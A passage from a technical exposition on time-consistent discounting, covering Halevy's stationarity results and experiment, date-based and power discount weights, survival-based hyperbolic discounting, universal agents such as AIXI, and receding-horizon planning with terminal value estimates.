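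The remaining case is $\gamma = 0$, where the agent cares only about the present reward. This agent fails the strict definition of time consistency, since no multiple of the first self's zero weight on time 2 can equal the later self's weight of 1. But it never reverses a strict preference, because its earlier selves are indifferent about later choices, the same kind of tie used in the theorem's proof.

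### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The corollary is one case of the pattern that Halevy found among stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. Imagine asking someone how large a payment would have to be for them to wait an extra week for it instead of taking $100. There are three versions of the question:

| Question | Date of answer | Date of $100 | Date of larger payment |
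|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | week 0 | week 0 | week 1 |
| Advance | week 0 | week 4 | week 5 |
| Repeat | week 4 | week 4 | week 5 |

If the person's preferences are stationary, the immediate and advance answers are equal, because postponing both payments by four weeks makes no difference. If they are time-invariant, the immediate and repeat answers are equal, because only the delay from the moment of choice matters. If they are time-consistent, the advance and repeat answers are equal, because the person ranks the same two dated payments the same way at both times. Any two of these equalities imply the third. Halevy's proof applies this reasoning to arbitrary payments, delays and dates.

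Each property corresponds to a condition on the discount matrix. The self at age $k$ is indifferent between a reward of $x$ at time $s$ and a reward of $y$ at time $t$ when $x\,d^k_s = y\,d^k_t$, so its preferences between such rewards depend only on the ratio $d^k_t / d^k_s$. Under time invariance, this ratio depends only on how far $s$ and $t$ are from $k$, so the discount is sliding, up to scale. Under stationarity, the ratio at a given age depends only on the gap $t-s$, so each column of the matrix is geometric, though the factor may differ between ages. Under time consistency, the ratio is the same at every age, so the columns are proportional.

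Four discounts from earlier in the discussion show how the properties combine:

| Discount | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, with one factor for life | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding weights 1, 1/2, 1/2, then zero | no | yes | no |
| Geometric, with the factor reset from 0.9 to 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| Power weights $t^{-2}$ | no | no | yes |

If a discount has any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency, it also has the third. A sliding discount is time-invariant, so it is time-consistent exactly when it is stationary. Every stationary sliding discount is geometric, so only geometric sliding discounts are time-consistent.

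Schwarz argues in *Time consistency and stationarity* that Halevy's result depends on definitions that treat the value of a payment as independent of what comes before and after it, although Halevy says that the paper imposes no such restriction. Schwarz's example is someone who likes wine now and then but not two days running. This person had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want a glass today. They know they will drink wine in nine days, so they would rather have none in ten days. This violates stationarity, yet when the tenth day comes, the person still prefers to go without.

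The objection does not affect the corollary, though it matters for preferences over goods. The discount weights apply to the rewards, not to the glasses, and the reward from a glass can depend on what happened the day before, like the diner's reward from pizza. An agent with geometric weights can therefore have exactly the preferences Schwarz describes and never change its plans.

Confusing stationarity, time invariance and time consistency has also led to mistakes about group decisions. According to Millner and Heal, several economists had claimed that a group's preferences are generally time-inconsistent unless one member dictates them. Suppose a planner averages the weights of two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The averages are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and so on, which are not geometric. The planner will therefore change plans if they restart this sequence each year, but not if they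 keep the weight originally given to each date. Millner and Heal argue that the group's preferences cannot be stationary but can be time-consistent if time invariance is not required, and that this requirement is often hard to justify for a group.

### Halevy's experiment

The students in Halevy's experiment answered the immediate, advance and repeat questions in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, so they could collect later payments without extra trouble. The later payment ranged from $99 to $110 in $1 steps, and the amount at which a student switched to it measured how much extra money the student required to wait a week. The students also answered the same questions with amounts one-tenth as large. A few students in each tutorial received payments based on the $100 lists, and the rest on the $10 lists.

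In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the advance answer or the repeat answer would count. Students who disliked risk might therefore have given the same answer twice as a hedge, which would have made them look more consistent than they were. To check this, Halevy ran a second version with other students, who did not know they would face the choice again. In this version, the repeat question came after five weeks, and only the repeat answer counted.

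Since no one can satisfy exactly two of the properties, every student falls into one of five groups. These are the results for the $100 lists:

| Properties satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
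| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

By this count, 48% of students in the main experiment and 42% in the second version were time-consistent. If differences of a dollar are treated as equality, because the lists could not measure anything finer, the shares rise to 60% and 56%. Halevy's main claim that at least half were consistent relies on this lenient count, as does the finding that about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. In the main experiment, 24 of 47 inconsistent students had stationary preferences under the lenient count, compared with 25 of 61 under the strict count.

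A fixed sliding curve requires time invariance, but only 12 of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment satisfied it. Only three of those 12 were more impatient about an immediate payment than about a distant one, the pattern economists usually give as the cause of time inconsistency. The students' impatience changed between week 0 and week 4. On average, they asked for $103.68 to wait a week from week 0, whether or not they later proved consistent, and $104.92 to wait a week from week 4.

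Halevy suggests that some students may have changed their choices because they were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the $100 at once in every row of either the immediate or the repeat list, and 21 of them gave different answers to the two questions. If a student unexpectedly ran out of money between the two dates, the later choice reflects new circumstances rather than a change of plan without new information.

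Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study this problem in experiments where people choose in advance and again after learning something. They prove that, for a broad class of preferences, such data rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Researchers rarely observe such complete reversals, so they need stronger assumptions to infer inconsistency. Halevy's counts also depend on assuming that nothing relevant changed for the students between the two dates.

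### The claim that only exponential discounting is consistent

Authors often omit the word "sliding" when they state the corollary. For example, Skalse and Abate (2025) write in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is "the only form of discounting that is temporally consistent". They refer to Strotz and to Lattimore and Hutter for a proof, but under Lattimore and Hutter's theorem any list of weights attached to dates is time-consistent.

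The claim is true under Skalse and Abate's definition of a discount function, a function $d(t)$ of the delay alone that the agent applies at every age. They call it temporally consistent if an agent that prefers one sequence of rewards to another still prefers it when both start $n$ steps later. Halevy calls this stationarity. It is equivalent to time consistency here because using the same function of delay at every age makes the agent's preferences time-invariant. Skalse and Abate also count $\gamma = 0$ as consistent, but their definition does not support this. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ cares only about the present, so it may prefer one sequence now but is indifferent between the two once both start later.

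*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on training robots to handle objects, has a similar derivation. It starts from a condition that it calls time-consistency or memorylessness, under which an extra delay $\Delta$ reduces the weight by the same proportion however long the agent has already had to wait:

$$\frac{D(\tau+\Delta)}{D(\tau)} = D(\Delta) .$$

When the discount function $D$ depends only on delay, stationarity gives $D(t+s) = D(t)D(s)$. The only continuous solutions with values in $(0, 1]$ are $D(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$ with $\lambda \ge 0$.

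Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, keep the two assumptions apart. They write $D(s,t)$ for the weight that an agent at time $s$ puts on a payoff at time $t$, with $D(s,s) = 1$, and require that

$$D(s,t) = D(s,u)\,D(u,t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D(s,t) = D(s+h,\,t+h) .$$

The equation on the left is the proportionality condition, since it makes the weights at time $u$ equal to the weights at time $s$ divided by $D(s,u)$. The equation on the right makes the discount sliding. Under mild conditions, the two together give the exponential form, but neither is enough alone. Hutter drew the same distinction twenty years earlier in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. He noted that non-geometric sliding discounts lead to inconsistent policies, then asked whether any other non-geometric discount avoids this. His answer was to tie each weight to a date, for example by giving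 the reward at step $k$ a weight of $1/k^2$.

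## Consistent discounts that change with age

A discount is time-consistent if it uses the same list of weights for calendar dates, $d_1, d_2, d_3, \dots$, at every age. In the discount matrix, this means $d^k_t = d_t$ for all $t \ge k$. The proportionality condition then holds with every $\alpha_k$ equal to 1, whatever the weights are. Lattimore and Hutter point out that every time-consistent discount has this form, apart from changes of scale that affect no decision.

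How steeply the agent discounts the future can still change a great deal over its life, because the remaining part of the list may be flatter or steeper than the part it has already used.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Hutter, in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures farsightedness by the effective horizon. Let $G_k = d_k + d_{k+1} + \cdots$ be the total weight from age $k$ on. The effective horizon at age $k$ is the smallest number of steps $h$ for which $G_{k+h} \le \tfrac12 G_k$, so the next $h$ rewards carry at least half of the remaining weight. Four lists give very different horizons:

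| Discount | Weight on time $t$ | Total weight from age $k$ | Effective horizon at age $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to time $m$, then 0 | $m-k+1$ | $(m-k+1)/2$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ |
| Quadratic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ |
| Power | $t^{-b}$ with $b>1$ | about $k^{-(b-1)}/(b-1)$ | about $(2^{1/(b-1)}-1)\,k$ |

An agent with a fixed lifetime has an effective horizon of half the time it has left. If the agent runs for 100 steps, its horizon is 50 steps at the first step and 10 at step 81. A geometric agent's effective horizon stays constant, at about 13.5 steps if $\gamma = 0.95$.

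With quadratic weights, the horizon equals the agent's age exactly. Each weight $1/(t(t+1))$ equals $1/t - 1/(t+1)$, so the weights from time $k$ onwards sum to $1/k$ because all the other terms cancel. The weights from time $2k$ onwards sum to $1/(2k)$, which is half as much, so the horizon at time $k$ is $k$ steps. An agent therefore looks about 10 steps ahead at time 10 and about 1,000 steps ahead at time 1,000.

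Power weights also make the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age $k$, at a ratio set by the exponent $b$. For large $k$, the horizon is about $3k$ when $b = 1.5$, $k$ when $b = 2$ and $0.41k$ when $b = 3$. Hutter finds this growth appealing partly because people of age $k$ seem to plan for no more than perhaps the next $k$ years. Under weights of $1/(t \ln^2 t)$, the horizon grows even faster, roughly as the square of the agent's age.

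### The value recursion

An agent with date-based weights can plan one step at a time, as a geometric agent does. Define the normalised value of a stream of rewards from time $t$ as

$$V_t = \frac{1}{G_t}\sum_{i=t}^{\infty} d_i r_i .$$

Dividing by $G_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 and has no effect on which policy is best. To derive the recursion, multiply both sides by $G_t$ and separate the first reward from the rest:

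$$G_t V_t = d_t r_t + \sum_{i=t+1}^{\infty} d_i r_i = d_t r_t + G_{t+1}V_{t+1} .$$

Dividing by $G_t$ again gives

$$V_t = \frac{d_t r_t + G_{t+1}V_{t+1}}{G_t} .$$

Since $d_t + G_{t+1} = G_t$, the current value is a weighted average of the present reward and the value at the next step. In a random environment, the expected value at the next step replaces $V_{t+1}$, and the agent chooses the action that maximises the right-hand side of the recursion. The agent keeps to its plans because the $V_{t+1}$ it uses in planning at time $t$ is the same quantity it will maximise at time $t+1$.

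For geometric weights, the present reward gets a share of $1-\gamma$ and the future gets $\gamma$, at every age. For quadratic weights the future's share is

$$\frac{G_{t+1}}{G_t} = \frac{1/(t+1)}{1/t} = \frac{t}{t+1} .$$

This is 1/2 at time 1, 0.9 at time 9 and 0.99 at time 99. The agent becomes steadily more farsighted, and it already accounted for this change when it made its earlier plans.

Suppose that at every step the agent can take a reward of 0.7 at once or wait one step for a reward of 1. Under quadratic weights, the reward at time $t+1$ has $t/(t+2)$ times the weight of the reward at time $t$. (This ratio differs from the future's share above, which compares total weights.) The ratio is 1/3 at time 1, 2/3 at time 4 and about 0.71 at time 5, so the agent takes the 0.7 at any time up to 4 and waits from time 5 on. At time 1 it already plans to wait at time 5, so it has not changed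 its mind when it does, though an observer might think it had.

Under quadratic weights, each step between dates has its own discount factor, which stays the same as the agent ages. An agent that used a single factor for its whole future, and raised it at each age to match the future's share, would be time-inconsistent, like the agent that reset its factor from 0.9 to 0.5.

### Why a designer might want a growing horizon

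A constant horizon limits how much reward an agent will give up to learn. When an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, trying an unfamiliar one may reduce its reward now, and what it learns helps only later. If it cares about little beyond the next 14 steps, the benefit of learning is limited, and at some point the agent stops experimenting. Hutter notes that for any $\gamma$ below 1, even an agent that plans perfectly given its beliefs can settle permanently on an inferior machine.

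If an agent's horizon grows with age, it has longer to use what it learns, so a test that gives up too much reward to be worthwhile at time 10 may be worthwhile at time 10,000. Lattimore and Hutter give this as a reason for power discounting, which leads to what Hutter calls self-optimising policies. In suitable classes of environments, these policies eventually do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

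A growing horizon also brings discounted value closer to the long-run average reward. For example, the average of a reward stream with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on tends to 1/2. Under geometric weights, the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon, so the normalised value swings between nearly 1 at the start of a run of 1s and nearly 0 at the start of a run of 0s. Under quadratic weights, the horizon covers more and more runs over time, and the value converges to 1/2.

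Hutter proves that, for any rewards and any non-increasing weights with a finite sum, the long-run average and the limit of the normalised value are equal if both exist. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the normalised value has a limit whenever the long-run average exists. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the long-run average exists whenever the normalised value has a limit. With power weights, the horizon grows in proportion to age, so either both limits exist or neither does.

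### Discounting as uncertain survival

A list of weights can also represent the agent's chances of surviving to collect its rewards. Lattimore and Hutter mention this interpretation for geometric weights, where an agent that has a known chance $1-\gamma$ of dying at each step, and does not care what happens afterwards, should discount by $\gamma$ per step.

Sozou (1998) asked what happens if the risk is constant but unknown. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) restates his result for reinforcement learning. Count time from 0, when the agent starts, and let $\lambda$ be the hazard rate, the rate at which something may stop the agent. If the agent knew $\lambda$, its chance of surviving to time $t$ would be $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose instead that its beliefs about $\lambda$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $\kappa$. Averaging over those beliefs gives

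$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{1}{\kappa}e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+\kappa t} ,$$

which is the hyperbolic curve. An agent that has survived to age $a$ has learned something about $\lambda$, because high rates would probably have stopped it sooner. Its chance of lasting another $s$ steps is

$$\frac{S(a+s)}{S(a)} = \frac{1+\kappa a}{1+\kappa(a+s)} = \frac{1}{1+\kappa' s}, \qquad \kappa' = \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa a} .$$

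The curve from the agent's current age onward is again hyperbolic, with the smaller constant $\kappa'$ in place of $\kappa$. If $\kappa = 1$, the agent estimates its chance of surviving one more step as 1/2 at the start and 10/11 at age 9.

This agent discounts hyperbolically at every age but is still time-consistent, because dividing by $S(a)$ only rescales a fixed set of weights, one for each date. For example, suppose $\kappa = 1$ and the agent can have a reward of 0.8 at time 9 or 1 at time 10. These are worth 0.08 and 0.091 at time 0, and 0.8 and 0.91 at time 9, so it prefers to wait both times. At time 0, however, it would choose 0.8 immediately over 1 a step later, which is worth only 0.5 to it. An experimenter who questioned it on a single day would therefore find the usual signs of hyperbolic discounting. An agent that kept $\kappa = 1$ at every age would plan at time 0 to wait for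 the larger reward, but would take the 0.8 at time 9.

The survival interpretation requires the agent to revise its beliefs about the hazard when it survives, and any other discounting it does must be geometric. The risk must also be the same whatever the agent does, since a list of weights cannot change with its actions. The exact hyperbola requires an exponential prior over the hazard, and other priors give other curves.

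Consistency here depends on updating. Halevy contrasts Sozou's model with one by Weitzman, in which the discount rate is constant but unknown. Azfar noted that Weitzman's framework leads to inconsistent choices. The models differ because an agent learns something about its risk of dying by surviving, but it can't learn the right discount rate merely from the passing of time.

Halevy proves that a time-consistent person becomes less impatient about more distant delays exactly when the hazard rate falls over time. This is hard to apply to human lifetimes because mortality rises after childhood. Halevy answers that people may not know how frail they are. Someone who survives learns that they are probably less frail than they feared, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing. The hazard can also be the risk that a promised payment never arrives, which may well decline once the promise has held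 for some time.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model cannot explain why people put off unpleasant tasks. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, most people in February would rather spend seven hours on their taxes on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they tend to postpone the work. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite. The longer the task goes without disappearing, the lower the hazard the person should expect, so they should discount less and become even more determined to do it on April 1.

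Dasgupta and Maskin are right that Sozou's model produces no procrastination, but it does not predict a shift in the other direction either. On every day before April 1, the relative weight of the two dates is $S(\text{April 15})/S(\text{April 1})$, so the ranking stays the same. Sozou's agent also has the same survival curve as one facing a known hazard that falls as $\kappa/(1+\kappa t)$, and Dasgupta and Maskin themselves conclude that a known, falling hazard leaves the preference unchanged. Their more lasting point is that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. It can describe how someone's answers vary between near and distant choices, which Sozou's model explains, or how their answer to one choice changes as it approaches, which the model does not explain.

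The exact hyperbola has a technical drawback too: its weights have an infinite sum. An exponential prior gives so much credence to hazards near zero that the agent's expected lifetime is infinite. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gamma distribution instead, a family that includes the exponential. With shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$, the chance of survival is

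$$S(t) = \left(1+\frac{t}{\beta}\right)^{-\alpha} .$$

With bounded rewards, the value is provably finite when $\alpha$ is greater than 1. At $\alpha = 1$, which is Sozou's case, it becomes infinite if rewards stay above some positive level. Setting $\beta = 1$ and counting time from 1 instead of 0 turns the formula into $t^{-\alpha}$. An agent should therefore use power discounting if it faces a constant hazard and has beliefs of this kind about it.

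### What each choice costs

A fixed lifetime requires the designer to know in advance when the agent will stop. Hutter observes that this is often impossible, since how long people let a system run may depend on how well it performs. If the agent runs past the end of its fixed lifetime, every remaining reward has zero weight, so it has no reason to choose one action over another. A fixed lifetime also prevents us from asking how the agent behaves in the long run.

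Geometric discounting requires choosing a constant $\gamma$, which permanently fixes the agent's horizon. Whatever horizon the designer chooses, some task needs a longer one. Hutter's example is that five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. The designer cannot fix this by raising $\gamma$ as the agent ages, because that would make the agent time-inconsistent.

Power weights don't require choosing a timescale, but they make the agent's behaviour depend on when its clock started. Two agents in identical circumstances, one at time 1 and the other at time 5, will choose differently between a reward of 0.7 now and a reward of 1 a step later. Restarting the clock also makes the agent inconsistent again. At time 10, an agent with quadratic weights plans to refuse 0.7 at time 11 in order to get 1 at time 12. If someone resets its counter to 1 just before the choice, it will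 take the 0.7. The reset would not affect a geometric agent, because geometric discounting is the only consistent discount that does not require the agent to know its age.

Keeping track of age also makes planning harder. In a known environment whose rules never change, a geometric agent needs only one value for each state. Schultheis and colleagues find that with other survival curves, both the value of a state and the best action in it depend on the time, so they train a neural network that takes the time as an input. Their value function weights a reward at time $\tau$ by $S(\tau)/S(t)$ when the agent is at time $t$. The weights are therefore consistent, although the paper introduces hyperbolic discounting to describe preference reversals.

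### Date-based weights in universal agents

Date-based weights are common in research on universal agents, theoretical agents meant to do well in almost any environment. The best known is AIXI, which plans for a mixture of all the environments that a program could describe, with more weight on the simpler ones. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) take AIXI's standard value to be the expected sum of $\gamma_t r_t$, where each weight $\gamma_t$ is fixed to a date and the weights have a finite sum.

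AIXI is model-based, meaning it predicts how the environment will respond and plans accordingly. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Kim and Lee, introduces AIQI, an agent with no such model. AIQI learns to predict the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps for each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally explores at random. Kim and Lee prove that if AIQI's candidate predictors include the correct one, its value eventually stays within any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They describe it as the first model-free agent with such a guarantee in general environments.

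The proof needs a fixed $H$ that captures nearly all the remaining weight at every age. For geometric weights with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a tolerance of 0.1, their conditions require $H$ to be 149 steps. To cover other date-based weights, Kim and Lee use the general value recursion and require the weights to shrink fast enough:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t} < \lambda \quad\text{for some } \lambda < 1 .$$

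The ratio between successive weights may vary from date to date. For example, weights that are multiplied alternately by 0.5 and 0.9 qualify. Quadratic weights do not qualify, because their ratio $t/(t+2)$ tends to 1. To leave out no more than a tenth of the remaining weight at time $t$, the agent would have to look $9t$ steps ahead, so no fixed $H$ is enough for its whole life. Power weights fail for the same reason. A growing horizon encourages an agent to keep exploring, but the proof does not cover weights that produce one, so AIQI has to rely on random exploration instead.

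Wyeth and Hutter give AIXI a single utility function over whole histories instead of a list of discount weights. A discounted sum of rewards with date-based weights is one such function, but another could favour steady rewards over fluctuating ones. To ensure that a best policy exists, they require the function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility. Continuity plays the same role as the requirement that the discounted far future stop mattering.

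If an agent has one utility function for its whole life, its earlier and later selves do not disagree. As the agent learns, it rules out histories that did not happen, but it judges the remaining ones as before. Wyeth and Hutter state that, for utilities they express as a particular kind of integral, a policy that is best at the start remains best at all later times, except in histories with probability zero.

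This approach can also represent risks that depend on what the agent does. In one example from the paper, at every step the agent can either earn 1 safely or try to earn 2 with a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With weights of $2^{-t}$, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The risk is part of the environment, and the weights express only the remaining preference for early rewards. A designer who also built the risk into the weights would count it twice.

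## Receding horizons and the cost of changing plans

An agent with a receding horizon looks a fixed number of steps $H$ ahead, acts once, and then looks $H$ steps ahead again from its new position. Lattimore and Hutter call this a constant horizon. Designers mostly use it to save computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every extra step. Engineers call this method model predictive control. The controller finds the best sequence of $H$ controls, applies the first and discards the rest (Bertsekas, 2024, *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*). The length of the horizon also matters in theory, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the design of AIXI.

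In its plain form, a receding horizon gives equal weight to every reward in the window and no weight to anything later:

$$d^k_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \le t \le k+H-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } t \ge k+H. \end{cases}$$

With $H=3$, the self at time 1 gives weight to times 1, 2 and 3, and the self at time 2 gives weight to times 2, 3 and 4. The weight on time 4 therefore changes from 0 to 1. The proportionality condition would require a constant $\alpha_2$ with $1 = \alpha_2 \times 0$, and no such constant exists. The condition fails in the same way at every later step, and for every finite $H$.

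The two selves also disagree about the new date as strongly as possible. The self at time 1 would not give up even a tiny reward at time 3 for a reward of 1 at time 4, while the self at time 2 would give up any reward smaller than 1. Every reward at time 3 between 0 and 1 therefore leads to a reversal. A one-step window is an exception because it corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, where earlier selves are indifferent about later choices. A fixed lifetime avoids the problem because its end date never moves.

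### The delay environment

Lattimore and Hutter use a simple environment to show how harmful this can be. At each time $t$ the agent can stop, which gives a reward of $t/(t+1)$ and nothing afterwards, or wait, which gives no reward at that step. The reward for stopping rises from 1/2 at time 1 to 2/3 at time 2 and 3/4 at time 3, and it approaches 1 as $t$ grows.

Suppose the window has length $H \ge 2$. At time $k$ the agent compares the stopping times $k, k+1, \dots, k+H-1$. Rewards at these times all have the same weight, and stopping at the last one gives the largest reward, so the agent plans to stop at $k+H-1$. At time $k+1$ the window extends to $k+H$, and the agent postpones stopping again. It never stops, and its total reward is zero.

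Each postponement is an improvement by the agent's current weights, though a shrinking one. Moving the stopping time from $t$ to $t+1$ gains

$$\frac{t+1}{t+2} - \frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{(t+1)(t+2)} .$$

At time 10, an agent with a two-step window passes up a reward of 10/11 to try for 1/132 more, which it will not collect either.

An agent with a window of one step compares 1/2 now with nothing, stops at once and gets 1/2. Looking further ahead therefore makes the agent worse off. Lengthening the window beyond two steps only raises the reward that the agent expects and fails to get, from 2/3 with a window of two steps to 100/101 with a window of 100.

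A geometric agent does stop. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and weights $0.9^t$, stopping at times 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525, so the agent plans to stop at time 3. It keeps to the plan and gets 3/4. In general, waiting from $t$ to $t+1$ is worthwhile only if

$$\gamma > \frac{t/(t+1)}{(t+1)/(t+2)} = 1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2} .$$

The right-hand side rises towards 1, so for any $\gamma$ below 1 the agent eventually does better by stopping than by waiting. A more patient agent stops later and collects a larger reward. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it stops at time 31 and gets 31/32.

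Hutter had already used a nearly identical environment in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, where he also considered an agent that maximises its total reward over a known lifetime of $m$ steps. This agent stops at step $m$, which is sensible for any finite $m$, but as $m$ grows the stopping time goes to infinity and the limiting policy earns nothing. The receding-horizon agent follows that same limiting policy, even though at each step it faces a short, finite problem with a clear best answer.

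### Why short lookahead often works in games

Chess programs have long searched to a limited depth, yet Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing agents. They suggest that most strategic games lack the delay environment's reward structure. A chess player who can win now does not get a larger prize for winning later, and the opponent can exploit a wasted move. But when the window is the only discounting, a win counts the same anywhere inside it, so the program has no reason to hurry unless its designers make early wins worth slightly more.

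Changes of plan can also be harmless. In the experiment by Lamont and colleagues, the planner looked ten steps ahead, and a reward of 1,000 lay at the end of a six-step path. With $\gamma$ of 0.6 or more, some of its plans followed the path to the first large reward and then switched to collecting small ones, because a second large reward lay beyond the tenth step. As the ten-step window moved forward, it came to include the second large reward, and the agent went for that instead. The agent collected 33,000 over 200 steps, the maximum possible. The planner had to look at least seven steps ahead to detect the large reward, and an agent that took only the small ones collected 792.

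The main difference between a real game program and the agent in the delay environment is that the game program estimates how good the position is at the edge of its window. Hutter notes that chess programs add this estimate as a heuristic reward at the last step of the search. Without it, a program that searches four moves ahead would not account for losing its queen on the fifth. Bertsekas describes the same structure in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, which searches many moves ahead and then scores the resulting positions with a neural network. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, combined a shorter search with simulated play and a similar score at the end.

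Deeper search can also lead to worse moves for reasons unrelated to discounting. Researchers have known since around 1980 that this happens in some artificial games, and they call it lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found it in a method that samples possible continuations and averages the results. They prove that in one family of games, a search that explores widely enough does worse the more it searches, even if it scores every position perfectly. Deep in the tree, the branches below a good move and a bad move contain nearly the same proportion of winning positions, so their averages are hard to tell apart.

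In earlier work reviewed by Nguyen and Ramanujan, the problem was worst in games with many possible moves per turn, neighbouring positions of very different value, and a coarse scoring scale. Most real games are not like this, but Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found pathological situations in chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle. In all of these cases the program misjudges its options, whereas the agent in the delay environment predicts every reward correctly and fails only because its discount weights change.

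### Adding the value of what lies beyond the window

A score at the edge of the window removes the inconsistency completely if it equals the best value the agent can still obtain from there. Suppose the agent's true preferences are a time-consistent list of weights $d_i$, and let $V^*(h)$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve from history $h$ under that list. At history $h_{<k}$ the agent chooses its next $H$ actions to maximise

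$$J^\pi(h_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\!\left[\,\sum_{i=k}^{k+H-1} d_i r_i \;+\; V^*(h_{<k+H})\right].$$

Any plan $\pi$ for the window, continued with a best policy from the edge onwards, gives a complete policy whose value under the full list is exactly $J^\pi(h_{<k})$. So $J^\pi(h_{<k})$ cannot exceed $V^*(h_{<k})$, and the opening of an optimal policy attains this bound. The plans that maximise $J$ are therefore exactly the first $H$ steps of optimal policies, and the agent's next action is one that an optimal policy could take.

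It remains to check that these actions add up to an optimal policy when the agent plans again at every step. Each action preserves the best achievable value, so after $n$ steps

$$V^*(h_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\,\sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1} d_i r_i \;+\; V^*(h_{<k+n})\right].$$

The last term goes to zero as $n$ grows because of the assumption that the far future stops mattering. The agent therefore collects the full $V^*(h_{<k})$, no matter how short its window is.

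In the delay environment with weights $0.9^t$, an agent with a two-step window now has three options at time 1. It can stop immediately for 0.450, stop at time 2 for 0.540, or reach the edge without stopping, which is worth 0.547. It waits until time 3 and then stops, as the geometric agent did. It stops only because the tail vanishes. If the agent gave all rewards equal weight forever, the edge value would be 1 at every date, and it would keep waiting.

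Control theorists use the same result. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, study how to steer a system back to rest at the lowest total cost. Here the edge value is a cost, called a terminal penalty, and the receding-horizon controller is optimal when this penalty is exact. If the penalty is instead approximated by a polynomial of degree $n$ that matches the true cost near the resting state, they prove that the error in the control shrinks roughly as $e^{-(n+1)\lambda T}$, where $T$ is the length of the window and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the optimally controlled system settles. This holds when the system starts close enough to rest and the controller replans at long enough intervals.

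Even with no terminal penalty, the error shrinks roughly as $e^{-2\lambda T}$. A window without one is much safer here than in the delay environment, presumably because the system is penalized for as long as it is away from rest, so delaying the correction increases the total penalty.

The right edge value is hard to find. *On receding-horizon approximation in time-varying optimal control* (2023) points out that suitable terminal penalties recover the lowest possible cost, but that computing them requires knowing the entire infinite-horizon problem in advance. Designers use a short window to avoid that computation, so in practice they estimate the edge value.

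Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_V$, and the agent discounts by $\gamma$ per step, with weight 1 on the present. An error at the edge affects the comparison of plans by at most $\gamma^H \varepsilon_V$. It may flatter a bad plan and count against a good one, so a single decision can lose up to $2\gamma^H\varepsilon_V$. The agent makes a new decision at every step, so the total loss is at most

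$$2\gamma^H\varepsilon_V\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon_V}{1-\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_V = 1$, the highest possible value is 10, and the bound is 18 for a one-step window, 7.0 for ten steps and 0.10 for fifty. The proof in *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds up one-step losses in the same way, which is why the paper's agent, AIQI, needs a window as long as 149 steps when $\gamma = 0.95$.

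*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) gives a version of this bound for robots that learn both the edge value and a model of their surroundings. Its denominator contains $1-\gamma^H$, which is correct for an agent that carries out all $H$ planned steps before planning again. An agent that replans at every step, as theirs does, can repeat its mistake more often, so the larger bound applies. Their analysis also includes the errors of the learned model, which build up along the planned path. A longer window therefore makes the agent rely less on the edge value and more on the model. The paper treats the bare window as the special case in which the estimated edge value is zero, where the error can be as large as the best value.

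### A bound on the regret

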